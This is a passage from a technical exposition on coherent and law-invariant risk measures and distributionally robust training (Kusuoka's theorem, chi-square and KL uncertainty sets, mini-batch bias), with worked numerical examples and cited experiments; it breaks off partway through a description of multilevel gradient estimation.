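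The converse is less obvious, but Kania (2026), in *Coherent Risk from Finite Models*, gives a short argument for it when the examples are equally likely. Let h_k be the risk of a loss that equals 1 on k examples and 0 on the others. By law invariance, h_k does not depend on which k examples are chosen. Any loss is its minimum plus a sum of bands like the rows of the table, each a constant times a loss of this kind. The bands are comonotone, so their risks add, and the numbers h_k determine the measure. The weight on the k-th largest loss is h_k − h_{k−1}.

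We still need to show that these weights do not grow with k. If one loss equals 1 on examples 1 and 2, and another equals 1 on examples 2 and 3, their sum is 2 on example 2 and 1 on examples 1 and 3. This is also the sum of two comonotone losses, one equal to 1 on example 2 alone and the other equal to 1 on all three examples, so its risk is h₁ + h₃. Subadditivity then gives h₁ + h₃ ≤ 2h₂, or h₃ − h₂ ≤ h₂ − h₁. The same argument with larger overlapping sets works for every k.

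### Kusuoka's theorem

Some law-invariant coherent measures are not spectral, but all of them are built from spectral ones. Kusuoka (2001), in *On Law Invariant Coherent Risk Measures*, considered bounded losses on a probability space without atoms, meaning that no single outcome has positive probability. A measure ρ on such a space is law-invariant and coherent, with the Fatou property, if and only if there is a set ℳ of probability distributions on the interval from 0 to 1 with

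ρ(X) = the supremum over m in ℳ of ∫ ES_α(X) m(dα).

Here ES_α is expected shortfall at α, and ES₀ is the largest possible loss, ignoring events of probability zero. Each m defines a mixture of expected shortfalls, and the supremum is the highest of these mixtures.

The version of Kusuoka's theorem for N equally likely examples follows from two facts established earlier: ρ(X) is the maximum of q·X over a closed convex uncertainty set 𝒬, and law invariance makes 𝒬 closed under permutation. For any q in 𝒬, the order of weights that maximizes the expected loss gives the largest weights to the largest losses, by the rearrangement inequality. If example i has a lower loss than example j but more weight, swapping the two weights raises the expected loss by (qᵢ − qⱼ)(xⱼ − xᵢ).

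The reordered q is also in 𝒬, so the maximum stays the same if we consider only weights in the same order as the losses. Each such list of weights defines a spectral measure, which is a mixture of expected shortfalls by the mixture formula. So ρ(X) is the maximum over a set of these mixtures. On an atomless probability space, Kusuoka's proof approximates the loss by losses with finitely many equally likely values and uses the Fatou property to pass to the limit.

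One mixture is often not enough. Kania uses the larger of two measures: the expected shortfall at 0.5, and 0.8 times the mean plus 0.2 times the expected shortfall at 0.1. On the running example these give 3.4 and 2.8, so the risk is 3.4. If nine losses are 0 and the tenth is 10, they give 2 and 2.8, so the risk is 2.8. Suppose the loss of 10 falls on the example that already has the largest loss in the running example. The two sets of losses are then comonotone, and the two measures of their sum are 5.4 and 5.6. The risk of the sum is 5.6, less than 3.4 + 2.8 = 6.2, so the combined measure is not additive for comonotone losses and cannot be spectral. The worst case over a chi-square ball, the subject of the next section, also needs a set of mixtures.

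Kusuoka also showed that expected shortfall at α is the smallest law-invariant coherent measure that is never below value at risk at the same level. This follows from the theorem. A loss that equals 1 with probability slightly above α, and 0 otherwise, has value at risk 1. A mixture of expected shortfalls equals 1 on this loss only if none of its levels exceeds that probability. As the probability falls to α, only mixtures of levels no higher than α remain, and expected shortfall at each of these levels is at least ES_α.

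### Why the Fatou property is automatic

Kusuoka assumed the Fatou property, which prevents the risk from jumping up in the limit when bounded losses converge in probability. *Law Invariant Risk Measures have the Fatou Property* (Jouini, Schachermayer and Touzi, 2006) showed that this assumption is unnecessary, and *Some properties of distortion risk measures* (Tsukahara, 2009) gave a simpler proof.

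Convergence in probability allows large errors on rare events, but translation and monotonicity alone control the difference in risk between two losses only when the losses are close at every outcome. Law invariance lets us handle these errors by spreading them out.

Suppose X and Y lie between −M and M, and Y is within ε of X except on a rare event B. We divide the outcomes into finitely many cells on which X varies by at most ε. In each cell, we choose m disjoint sets with the same probability as the part of B in that cell. Since B is rare and there are no atoms, m can be large. We then rearrange Y in m ways, each time swapping its values on the part of B in every cell with its values on a different one of that cell's m sets.

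Each rearrangement has the same distribution as Y and therefore the same risk, so by convexity their average has risk at most ρ(Y). At any outcome, at most one of the m rearrangements takes its value from B, so the average is within 2ε + 2M/m of X everywhere. Hence ρ(X) ≤ ρ(Y) + 2ε + 2M/m. Along a convergent sequence, we can make ε as small and m as large as we like, which proves the Fatou property.

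The argument requires bounded losses. *Automatic Fatou Property of Law-invariant Risk Measures* (2021) gives a counterexample on certain larger spaces. The counterexample is the mean plus a term that depends only on the most extreme part of the tail and is zero for every bounded loss. If we cap an unbounded loss at higher and higher levels, the term stays at zero, but it can be positive for the uncapped loss.

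### Atoms of unequal size

Kusuoka's theorem can fail if outcomes have unequal probabilities. In the earlier case of two examples with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, every coherent measure is law-invariant, including the one that equals the loss on the second example. If the loss is 1 on the first example and 0 on the second, this measure is 0 but the mean loss is 0.6. Every expected shortfall is at least the mean, so no mixture of them can give 0.

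*Uniqueness of Kusuoka Representations* (Pichler and Shapiro, 2018) describes a general family of such counterexamples, which average the loss over all outcomes with a given probability. This average is law-invariant if no group of these outcomes has the same total probability as a group of the others. For example, if three outcomes have probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the loss on the first is not law-invariant, because the other two together also have probability 0.5.

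Pichler and Shapiro confirm that the theorem holds for any finite number of equally likely outcomes, which covers ordinary training sets. Examples can also have unequal weights, as when some survey respondents count more than others. If two examples have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, we can treat them as three and two copies of probability 0.2 each and require law invariance over all five copies. This rules out the counterexample, because exchanging a copy of the first example with a copy of the second would change its value.

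### When the representation is unique

Kusuoka proved that on a space without atoms, two mixtures of expected shortfalls that give every bounded loss the same risk are identical, so a spectral measure has only one mixture. When a risk measure is the maximum over a set of mixtures, that set is not unique, because we can add a mixture that never exceeds the maximum of the others. For example, {ES₀.₅} and {ES₀.₅, mean} define the same measure, since the mean is never higher than ES₀.₅.

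Pichler and Shapiro proved that there is nevertheless a smallest closed set representing the measure, contained in all the others. Their result covers real-valued measures on losses whose p-th power has a finite mean, for some finite p ≥ 1. Comparing mixtures two at a time may not be enough to find this set. In Kania's example, neither of the two mixtures is redundant, since each has the higher value for some loss. If we add their average as a third mixture, we can drop it because its value is never above both of the others, even though neither of them alone is always at least as high.

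On ten equally likely examples, even a single mixture of expected shortfalls is unique only if we restrict its levels to 0.1, 0.2, …, 1. As calculated above, the expected shortfall at 0.25 equals a mixture of those at 0.2 and 0.3. The two can differ on a larger dataset, so an objective for ten examples does not determine one for the population.

### From finite samples to a population

Suppose the objective for each sample size 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on is a law-invariant coherent risk measure. Kania shows that these objectives all come from one law-invariant coherent risk measure of the population if and only if duplicating every example leaves the value unchanged. The population measure is then unique.

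A common shortcut for expected shortfall fails this test. At α = 0.25 with ten examples, a program might round 2.5 down and average the two largest losses, which gives 5 on the running example. If every example appears twice, the tail contains exactly five of the twenty losses (6, 6, 4, 4 and 3), which average 4.6. The rounded rule is coherent at each sample size, but its meaning changes with the size of the dataset or batch. If we instead include the third-largest of the original ten losses at half weight, we get 4.6 both times. Passing the test does not make an estimate accurate, because duplicated examples are not new evidence.

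Kania's condition for accurate estimation uses c(t), the risk of a loss that equals 1 with probability t and 0 otherwise. For a spectral measure, c(t) is the distortion g(t). Reliable estimation over all distributions on a fixed bounded range is possible if and only if c(t) falls to 0 as t does. Expected shortfall at α meets this condition because c(t) is t/α for small t. The maximum does not, because c(t) is 1 for every positive t. A loss with probability 0.001 is missing from 1,000 independent examples 37% of the time, and no method can then determine from the data whether it exists.

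Kania also shows that, with probability at least 95%, the value from n independent examples is within B × c(u) of the population value, where B is the width of the range of losses and u = √(log 40/(2n)). For expected shortfall at 0.2 and 1,000 examples, this bound is 0.21 times the range. At 0.05 it is 0.86 times the range, which is almost useless, and reducing it to 0.09 takes 100,000 examples. The bound holds for every distribution on the range, and Kania does not claim that it is the best possible, so the typical error may be much smaller.

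One remedy for measures that can't be estimated reliably is to raise every expected-shortfall level below some floor to the floor itself. With a floor of 0.01, half the mean plus half the maximum becomes half the mean plus half the expected shortfall at 0.01. The new measure can be estimated reliably, but it can be lower than the original by half the range of the losses, however low the floor is. The floor makes estimation easier by changing the measure, and the rare large losses that made the original hard to estimate remain just as hard to find.

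### Noise and averages

Kusuoka's theorem implies that any property shared by all expected shortfalls also holds for every law-invariant coherent measure ρ, provided that mixing and taking a supremum preserve the property. For example, each expected shortfall lies between the mean and the maximum, so ρ does too.

Adding mean-zero noise never lowers the risk either. Let N be noise whose average is zero at every value of the loss X. Since (x − η)₊ is convex in x, averaging (X + N − η)₊ over the noise gives at least (X − η)₊. The threshold formula η + E[(X − η)₊]/α is therefore at least as high for X + N as for X at every η, and so is its minimum, the expected shortfall. For instance, a model with a loss of 2 on every example never has a higher risk than one with a loss of 1 on half the examples and 3 on the other half.

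Noise that averages zero only overall can lower expected shortfall. In the running example, N = 2 − X has mean zero, but X + N always equals 2. Adding N lowers every expected shortfall at a level below 1, because it reduces the high losses and raises the low ones.

### Reweighting by loss alone

The finite proof also shows how law-invariant coherent objectives weight individual examples. Training follows a weighted average of the examples' gradients at the current parameters, with worst-case weights that can be chosen so that a larger loss never gets less weight than a smaller one. With a spectral measure, the list of weights is fixed, and the ranks of the losses alone determine which example gets which weight. Pichler expresses this as a worst case over all ways of assigning the weights, which is attained when the ranks of the weights and losses match. With other law-invariant measures,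 the sizes of the losses can also change the list, as in Kania's example.

An example's content affects its weight only through its loss. Suppose two models for sorting emergency calls both have the ten losses of the running example, but the losses of 4 and 6 fall on calls about chest pain for the first model and on wrong numbers for the second. Half the mean plus half the expected shortfall at 0.2 is 3.5 for both models, and the calls with losses of 4 and 6 each get weight 0.30 in training. Every other law-invariant objective also ranks the two models equally, although a hospital would strongly prefer the second.

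Such an objective also cannot increase the weight of a group as a whole. If two calls in a rare dialect have losses of 0 and 6, they get weights of 0.05 and 0.30. A developer who expects more calls in that dialect would want to raise both weights, including the weight of the call the model already handles well. A law-invariant uncertainty set may contain a distribution that raises both, but it then also contains every permutation of that distribution, and training uses the one that is worst for the current model.

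In finance, Shen, Van Oosten and Wang (2024), in *Partial Law Invariance and Risk Measures*, object to law invariance for a related reason. An insurer may have enough data to know the distribution of its property claims, but only a short price history for a stock. Even if the two estimated loss distributions match, the stock deserves more caution because its estimate is less reliable. They therefore require losses with the same distribution to have the same risk only when the losses depend on events whose probabilities are well known. One of their constructions takes the worst case over distributions that leave the probabilities of these events unchanged.

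A developer can use a similar construction in training if they know how common each group will be in use. Suppose the ten examples form two groups of five, each of which will remain half of the data, while the density ratio of any example can rise to 2.5. The worst case then puts each group's half of the weight on its two largest losses. If the groups have losses 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 and 2, 2, 3, 4, 6, these average 1 and 5, so the objective is 3. Expected shortfall at 0.4, which has the same limit on the density ratio but ignores the groups, is 3.75. If the same losses are instead grouped as 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 0, 1, 1, 2, 6, the averages are 3.5 and 4, and the objective is also 3.75. Knowing the group shares therefore lowers the objective only for the first grouping, by ruling out some shifts, and using them requires a group label for every training example.

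## Chi-square and Kullback–Leibler uncertainty sets

Expected shortfall limits the density ratio w of each example separately. A common alternative limits how far the ratios are from 1 on average. Let f be a convex function with f(1) = 0. The f-divergence of an alternative distribution Q from the reference distribution P is E[f(w)], where E is the expectation under P. The f-divergence ball of radius r contains every Q with E[f(w)] ≤ r.

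The chi-square distance uses f(w) = (w − 1)², and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, also called relative entropy, uses f(w) = w log w. Both are zero when Q equals P and positive otherwise.

The worst-case expected loss over such a ball is coherent because the ball is a non-empty, closed and convex set of distributions. When the examples are equally likely, this worst-case loss is also law-invariant, because shuffling the weights among the examples does not change the average of f(w).

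### The dual problem

Finding the worst distribution directly means choosing one weight for every example. The dual problem replaces these weights with two numbers, a threshold η and a multiplier λ. Let Z be the loss, and let f*(s) be the highest value of st − f(t) over t ≥ 0. For every Q in the ball, every η and every λ > 0,

E[wZ] ≤ E[wZ] + η(1 − E[w]) + λ(r − E[f(w)])
= η + λr + E[w(Z − η) − λf(w)]
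≤ η + λr + λE[f*((Z − η)/λ)].

The first step adds a term that is zero because E[w] = 1 and a term that is nonnegative because Q is in the ball. The last step replaces the weight on each example with a value that maximizes the expression. By convex duality, minimizing the last line over η and λ gives the worst-case expected loss if r > 0. Duchi and Namkoong (2018) note in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* that if the loss is convex in the model's parameters θ, the last line is jointly convex in θ, η and λ.

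Expected shortfall fits the same pattern. If f is 0 up to 1/α and infinite above that, then λf*((Z − η)/λ) is (Z − η)₊/α. The term λr vanishes as λ goes to 0, which leaves the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula.

For the Cressie–Read family of divergences, we can eliminate λ. This family has a parameter k, and for k > 1 its functions are

f_k(t) = (tᵏ − kt + k − 1)/(k(k − 1)).

At k = 2 this is (t − 1)²/2, so a radius of ρ in Duchi and Namkoong's convention is a chi-square radius of 2ρ here. As k approaches 1, the family approaches the KL divergence. Since E[w] = 1, the condition E[f_k(w)] ≤ ρ is the same as E[wᵏ] ≤ cᵏ, with c = (1 + k(k − 1)ρ)^(1/k). Write k* for k/(k − 1). Duchi and Namkoong's simplified formula for the worst case is

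the minimum over η of η + c(E[(Z − η)₊^k*])^(1/k*).

They derive it by minimising the dual over λ, but Hölder's inequality gives a shorter proof:

E[wZ] = η + E[w(Z − η)] ≤ η + E[w(Z − η)₊] ≤ η + (E[wᵏ])^(1/k) (E[(Z − η)₊^k*])^(1/k*).

The first factor in the last product is at most c. If the ball is too small to allow all the weight to fall on the largest losses, every inequality holds with equality for some threshold η, and the worst-case weights are proportional to (Z − η)₊^(1/(k−1)). Above the threshold, the weight is proportional to the excess Z − η at k = 2 and to its square at k = 1.5. A larger k makes these weights more equal. As k → ∞ with c fixed, the result is expected shortfall at 1/c, which weights the whole tail equally.

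### Chi-square balls and the variance

For a chi-square ball of radius r, the formula becomes

the minimum over η of η + √(1 + r) √E[(Z − η)₊²].

There is an even simpler expression for small radii. Let m be the mean loss and V its variance. Since w − 1 has mean zero,

E[wZ] − m = E[(w − 1)(Z − m)] ≤ √(rV),

by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Equality requires w = 1 + √(r/V)(Z − m). If none of these weights is negative, they form a distribution in the ball, and the worst-case expected loss is exactly m + √(rV).

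The running example has losses 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4 and 6, with mean 2 and variance 3.2. The formula gives 2 + √0.64 = 2.8 at radius 0.2 and 2 + √2.56 = 3.6 at radius 0.8. These are the worst density ratios at three radii:

| Loss | r = 0.2 | r = 0.8 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 1.50 | 1.62 |
| 4 | 1.50 | 2.00 | 2.57 |
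| 6 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 4.46 |
| Worst-case expected loss | 2.80 | 3.60 | 4.46 |

At radius 0.8 the weight on the two smallest losses, both 0, reaches zero, and beyond this radius the variance formula fails. At radius 2 the variance formula would give 4.53, but only by putting negative weights on those two losses. The dual formula still holds and gives 4.46, with a threshold of 1.28. In general, the variance formula holds as long as r is at most V divided by the square of the difference between the mean and the smallest loss.

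The worst-case expected loss over a chi-square ball stays monotone because the mean-plus-standard-deviation formula fails at larger radii. The mean plus one standard deviation rises when one of ten losses of 6 drops to 0, so it is not monotone. The formula would give this same value for the chi-square ball of radius 1, but for these losses it holds only up to radius 0.11. Beyond that, the worst-case distribution puts no weight on the example with zero loss, and the worst-case expected loss stays at 6.

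By the mixture formula from the previous section, the weights at radius 0.8 give a mixture of expected shortfalls at levels 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8, with mixture weights 0.1, 0.1, 0.15, 0.25 and 0.4. These expected shortfalls are 6, 5, 13/3, 3.4 and 2.5, so the mixture is 0.6 + 0.5 + 0.65 + 0.85 + 1 = 3.6. The mixture weights change with the losses, so the measure is not spectral. If the largest loss rises from 6 to 10, the density ratio on the loss of 4 at radius 0.2 falls from 1.5 to 1.26, even though that loss keeps the same rank.

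### Kullback–Leibler balls and exponential weights

For a KL ball, maximising w(Z − η) − λw log w on each example gives weights proportional to e^(tZ), where t = 1/λ. After we eliminate η, the worst-case expected loss is

the minimum over t > 0 of (log E[e^(tZ)] + r)/t.

Suppose t = log 2, so that each extra unit of loss doubles the weight. The hardest example in the running example gets 64/104 of the weight, and the expected loss is 494/104 = 4.75. This distribution has a KL divergence of 0.95 from the reference distribution, so 4.75 is the worst-case expected loss over a KL ball of that radius.

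With r = log(1/α), the measure is called entropic value at risk. Amir Ahmadi-Javid introduced it in *Entropic Value‐at‐Risk* (2012) as the tightest upper bound on value at risk that follows from Chernoff's inequality. For any t > 0, the inequality bounds the probability of a loss of at least a by E[e^(tZ)]/e^(ta). Setting this bound equal to α and solving for a gives (log E[e^(tZ)] + log(1/α))/t, and minimizing over t gives entropic value at risk. Because expected shortfall at α is the smallest law-invariant coherent measure that is never below value at risk, entropic value at risk is also at least as high as expected shortfall. Ahmadi-Javid also defined similar coherent measures with other functions f, which *Entropy Based Risk Measures* (2018) develops further.

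The entropic risk measure has a similar name but is not coherent. It fixes t in advance and equals (log E[e^(tZ)])/t. This is the highest value of E[wZ] − E[w log w]/t over all density ratios w, so it penalises distant distributions instead of excluding them. It is a convex risk measure but violates positive homogeneity. At t = log 2, the running example scores 3.38, slightly better than a constant loss of 3.5. If a change of units doubles every loss, the ranking reverses, with scores of 8.80 and 7.

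Delbaen (2015) points out in *Remark on the Paper "Entropic Value-at-Risk"* that entropic value at risk comes from entropic risk measures shifted by a term that depends on the level. For losses, it is the lowest value, over all t > 0, of the entropic risk with parameter t plus r/t, where r depends on the level. Doubling the losses halves the best t and doubles the result, which restores positive homogeneity.

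Tilted empirical risk minimisation trains a model on the entropic risk of its losses,

(1/t) log((e^(tℓ₁) + … + e^(tℓ_N))/N),

where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i. The gradient weights each example in proportion to e^(tℓᵢ). As t falls to 0 the objective approaches the average loss, and as t grows it approaches the largest loss. A negative t reduces the weight of high losses instead, which makes training more outlier-resistant but gives up protection against shifts towards hard examples.

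A model that minimises the worst case over a KL ball also minimises the tilted loss at the corresponding t, as long as that t is finite and positive. With a ball, the developer fixes the size of the shift and t adapts to the losses, whereas fixing t in the tilted loss makes the size of the shift covered depend on the scale and spread of the losses.

### Small groups and rare events

The data distribution restricted to a group that makes up a fraction α of the data has a density ratio of 1/α inside the group and 0 outside. Its chi-square distance from the reference distribution is 1/α − 1, and its KL divergence is log(1/α). Balls with these radii contain the distribution of every group of at least that size. To protect every group that makes up a fifth of the data, we need a chi-square radius of 4 or a KL radius of log 5, about 1.61. On the running example, the worst-case expected loss is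 5.2 for the chi-square ball and 5.5 for the KL ball, while the expected shortfall at 0.2 is exactly 5. Expected shortfall gives the lowest bound because its uncertainty set lies inside both balls. The balls also allow weights above 5 on a few examples if the rest of the distribution changes less.

A single example is a group making up 1/n of the data, so a KL ball of radius log n contains the distribution that puts all its weight on the hardest of n examples. For 2,000 examples, this radius is only 7.6. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) notes that increasing the KL radius beyond this point does not change the objective. The corresponding chi-square radius is 1,999.

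KL balls allow much larger increases in the probability of rare events than comparable chi-square balls. For density ratios close to 1, the KL divergence is about half the chi-square distance, so a KL radius of 0.1 and a chi-square radius of 0.2 permit similar small shifts. But the KL ball can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million event to about 1.2%, while the chi-square ball can raise it to only 0.045%.

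*The Scaling Behaviors in Achieving High Reliability via Chance-Constrained Optimization* (2025) examines how these uncertainty sets affect the minimum cost of a decision whose probability of failure must not exceed a given limit. If large losses are sufficiently rare, protecting against every distribution in a chi-square ball raises the cost by at most a constant factor, however reliable the decision must be. With a KL ball, the extra cost grows exponentially. In one example with a KL radius of 0.1, the extra cost was 33% at 95% reliability and 120% at 99.2%.

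The worst-case expectation over the population can be infinite. Duchi and Namkoong point out that for it to be finite over a KL ball, E[e^(tZ)] must be finite for some positive t, whereas for a Cressie–Read ball only the k*-th moment must be finite, which for chi-square means a finite variance. The worst case on a finite training set is always finite, so a developer could miss the problem and see only that the objective keeps rising as the dataset grows.

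### The price in data

Duchi and Namkoong studied the gap between the learned model's worst-case loss and the best achievable one, for bounded losses and a fixed radius. They proved that, up to a logarithmic factor, the gap shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/max(k*, 2)), where n is the number of training examples, and that no method can guarantee a faster rate over all distributions. For k ≥ 2, which includes chi-square, this is n^(−1/2), the usual rate for averages, and halving the gap takes 4 times as much data. At k = 1.5 the rate is n^(−1/3), and halving the gap takes 8 times as much data. At k = 1.25 it is n^(−1/5), which requires 32 times as much.

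Rare large losses cause the slowdown. Suppose the loss is M with a small probability p and 0 otherwise. Raising this probability to q contributes p(q/p)ᵏ to E[wᵏ]. The bound on E[wᵏ] therefore allows q up to a constant times p^(1/k*), which can be far larger than p.

If p = 1/n, the training set often contains no loss of M and is then indistinguishable from a training set drawn from a population where the loss is always 0, but the worst-case losses of the two populations differ by a constant times Mn^(−1/k*). For n = 1,000, the factor n^(−1/k*) is 0.03 at k = 2, 0.10 at k = 1.5 and 0.25 at k = 1.25. For k above 2, this difference is smaller than ordinary sampling noise, which then determines the rate. With a KL ball, q is roughly r/log(1/p) for very small p, so the same argument shows that the guaranteed error cannot fall faster than 1/log n.

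These rates describe the least favourable populations. Duchi and Namkoong also proved that the learned parameters converge at the usual n^(−1/2) rate when the population is fixed and meets certain smoothness conditions.

*Sample Average Approximation for Distributionally Robust Optimization with φ-divergences* (2026) gives a single method for deriving such bounds and shows that its upper and lower bounds match for expected shortfall, KL and the Cressie–Read family, including chi-square. Duchi and Namkoong's upper bound becomes infinite as the radius shrinks to zero, even though the objective approaches the ordinary average. *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences* (2026) fixes this for classifiers judged by whether each prediction is right or wrong, and recovers the classical rates at radius zero.

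### Handwritten and typed digits

Duchi and Namkoong tested chi-square training on images of digits. They replaced between 0% and 10% of the 60,000 handwritten training images in the MNIST dataset with typed digits in various fonts. The training data did not indicate which images were typed. They trained a linear classifier on features from LeNet, a small neural network already trained on the images.

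They compared empirical risk minimisation with chi-square training at several radii. The table shows the percentage of typed test digits each method misclassified, with empirical risk minimisation first and chi-square training at ρ = 50 second. This radius is 100 in the convention without the factor of one half.

| Typed share of training data | 0% | 0.1% | 0.17% | 1% | 1.67% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
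| All digits | 17.35 → 16.78 | 12.14 → 10.40 | 11.05 → 9.48 | 6.01 → 5.18 | 5.07 → 3.82 | 2.10 → 0.61 |
| Digit 9 | 30.12 → 25.98 | 21.95 → 17.03 | 19.00 → 10.83 | 10.73 → 5.81 | 9.35 → 4.13 | 3.44 → 0.59 |
| Digit 6 | 35.63 → 38.39 | 21.06 → 14.27 | 19.69 → 12.80 | 7.97 → 7.97 | 6.59 → 5.91 | 1.77 → 0.39 |
| Digit 3 | 6.69 → 6.69 | 6.89 → 6.99 | 6.89 → 7.19 | 4.92 → 3.54 | 4.63 → 3.54 | 2.66 → 0.69 |

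When typed digits made up 10% of the training data, chi-square training removed 71% of the errors on them. With no typed digits in the training data, it removed only 3%, and the error on digit 6 rose by almost three percentage points. Reweighting handwritten images can emphasise the unusual ones, but nothing ensures that these resemble typed digits. Adding 0.1% typed digits to the training data reduced the error of empirical risk minimisation from 17.35% to 12.14%, a larger improvement than chi-square training achieved without them.

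A chi-square radius of 100 covers every group that makes up at least 1/101 of the training data. When typed digits make up 1% or more of the data, the objective is therefore an upper bound on their average training loss. The objective is not an upper bound at shares of 0.1% and 0.17%, but the overall error still fell by more than 1.5 points at those shares.

On handwritten digits, the error stayed below 1% at every radius, and chi-square training lowered accuracy by at most 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points. This loss is small, but it applies to most of the data. If a tenth of the images the model sees in use are typed, a gain of 1.49 points on them raises overall accuracy by 0.15 points, which the loss on handwritten images could cancel. The method is worth using here if typed digits matter more than their share suggests, or if they may become more common.

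Chi-square training also improved results on hard cases in the other experiments. In a task with 120 dog breeds, it raised accuracy on the hardest breed from 3% to 17%, counting a prediction as correct if the right breed was among the top five. Average accuracy also rose, from 28% to 38%, which protection against shifts does not explain. Duchi and Namkoong suspect that the objective also reduced overfitting, so the gain on the hardest breed may have the same cause. In predicting crime rates in US communities, chi-square training considerably reduced the largest errors, while the median error stayed about the same or rose slightly.

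### Choosing the radius

The right radius depends on whether the ball has to cover sampling error or a distribution shift. Sampling error shrinks as the dataset size n grows, so a radius that covers it can shrink in proportion to 1/n. With a chi-square radius of 2.71/n, the variance formula gives the mean plus 1.645 standard errors, the usual upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval. *DARC* (2026), a method for choosing among a language model's responses, applies the same correspondence to rewards, subtracting the penalty from the mean. It treats the radius as a convenient way to express estimation error and doesn't claim that the two kinds of uncertainty are the same.

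*An information identity reveals the geometry of deviation events* (2026) notes that a ball can be so small that it almost never contains the true population and still give the required guarantee against sampling error. Suppose there are 100 possible outcomes and 1,000 examples. A KL ball needs a radius of about 0.062 to contain the population with 95% probability, because it must allow for errors in 99 independent probabilities. A radius of about 0.0014 is enough to bound the average loss of one fixed model with the same confidence, because only one number is uncertain.

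If the radius is meant to cover a distribution shift, it should not shrink with n, since more data from the old distribution does not bring the new one closer. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, bound the excess loss after a shift for Wasserstein balls, which can also contain distributions on new examples. One term of the bound falls as the ball gets closer to the new distribution, but another rises with the radius. If the size of the shift is known but its direction is not, the size can serve as the radius. With no information about the shift, reliable learning is generally impossible.

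Another approach is to weigh the added protection against the increase in average loss. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) measures how sensitive a decision's expected loss is to a very small uncertainty set. For smooth f-divergences this sensitivity is the variance of the loss, so a developer can train at several radii, plot mean against variance, and stop where reducing the variance further would raise the mean too much. Sensitivity differs between families of uncertainty sets, so the same approach can help choose between them. But it relies on small shifts, and at a large radius the worst case may depend on a few extreme losses that the variance describes poorly.

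Duchi and Namkoong regard the lack of guidance on choosing f and the radius as the most important limitation of their method, and suggest two heuristics. One is to divide the training data into five groups by the value being predicted, hold out a fifth of each group, and choose the settings with the lowest loss on the worst held-out group. The other is to tune on a small dataset from a group known to be harder than average. They tried the second heuristic in a simulation with 1,000 training examples and 100 tuning examples. The chosen model did well on an even harder group absent from both datasets, with little loss in average performance.

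## Training with these objectives on large datasets

Stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train on a large dataset, draws a small random batch of examples at each step and moves the parameters θ against the average of their gradients. For the average loss, this batch gradient is an unbiased estimate, meaning that over many batches it averages to the gradient on the whole dataset. For the objectives of the previous sections, the estimate from a batch is biased, because an example's weight depends on how its loss compares with all the others. Finding the right weights requires all N losses at the current θ, and these change at every step.

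An obvious shortcut is to treat each batch as if it were the whole dataset. For expected shortfall at 0.2 and batches of five, this means following the gradient of the largest loss in each batch. The true value for the losses 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4 and 6 is 5. If we draw five of them with replacement, the largest is at most 0 with probability 0.2⁵, at most 1 with probability 0.5⁵, and so on, so its expected value is

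(1 − 0.2⁵) + (1 − 0.5⁵) + (1 − 0.7⁵) + (1 − 0.8⁵) + 2(1 − 0.9⁵) ≈ 4.29.

Batches of ten give 4.58, and batches of one give the mean, 2.

Drawing more batches of the same size doesn't help, because each has the same expected value. On average, batches of five put weight 0.41 on the loss of 6, 0.26 on the loss of 4 and 0.33 on the other eight examples, whereas expected shortfall puts 0.5 on each of the two largest losses. The shortcut therefore minimises a different spectral measure, the expected largest of five draws, which is called an extremile. Once α is below one over the batch size, lowering it further has no effect, because no weight in a batch can exceed 1. With batches of 64, for example, training at α = 0.01 is the same as training at α = 0.001.

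The mini-batch estimate of CVaR is never biased upward, because the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula minimizes over one shared threshold for the whole dataset, but over a separate threshold for each batch.

### Descent on the threshold

One remedy is to train the threshold η together with the model, since the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula then gives an unbiased gradient even from a single example:

1. Draw an example and compute its loss.
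2. If the loss is above η, move θ against the example's gradient multiplied by 1/α, and raise η by 1/α − 1 steps.
3. Otherwise, leave θ unchanged and lower η by one step.

When α = 0.2, each sampled loss above η raises η by four steps and each loss below η lowers it by one, so η settles where a fifth of the losses lie above it. Four out of five examples then contribute nothing to the gradient for θ. When α = 0.01, 99 out of 100 contribute nothing and the gradient of the remaining one is multiplied by 100, which makes the steps noisy. If η drifts too low, nearly every example's gradient is multiplied by 100.

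*Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Levy, Carmon and colleagues, 2020) uses a digit-recognition task to compare threshold descent with the batch method described next. The two did about equally well at α = 0.02, but threshold descent fell further behind as α dropped towards 0.0002, where the tail contains only about 12 of the 60,600 training images. Changing the step size for η made little difference.

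For a chi-square ball, the dual problem also divides the loss by the multiplier λ, so the gradient can become very large as λ approaches zero. Levy and colleagues cite earlier work by Namkoong and Duchi in which this version failed to converge in practice.

### Worst-case weights inside each batch

The shortcut from the start of this section is also a serious method if the batches are large enough. At each step it does the following:

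1. Draw b examples and compute their losses.
2. Find the worst-case weights for these b losses alone, which takes about as long as sorting them.
3. Move θ against the weighted average of the b gradients.

Levy and colleagues note that Ordered SGD, an existing method that uses only the k highest losses in each batch, is essentially this method applied to expected shortfall. They prove that the bias for expected shortfall is at most a constant times B/√(αb) if the losses lie between 0 and B. By Kusuoka's theorem, the bias for a chi-square ball is then at most the largest mixture of these biases.

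Replacing the fixed ball with a penalty on the chi-square distance makes the bias fall faster, as 1/b. The bias also falls as 1/b for all these objectives if the quantile function of the loss has no jumps or very steep stretches. Without such a condition, the bounds are nearly the best possible, because losses with only two values nearly attain them.

### Multilevel estimation

A batch of 5,000 has little bias but costs 5,000 gradients per step. The multilevel Monte Carlo estimator gets the same expected gradient from far fewer examples on average. It starts from a small base size, such as 10, and adds a correction:

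1. Toss a coin until it lands heads, up to a maximum of nine tosses, and let j be the number of tosses.
2. Draw 10 × 2ʲ examples and compute the worst-case gradient for the whole batch and for each half separately.
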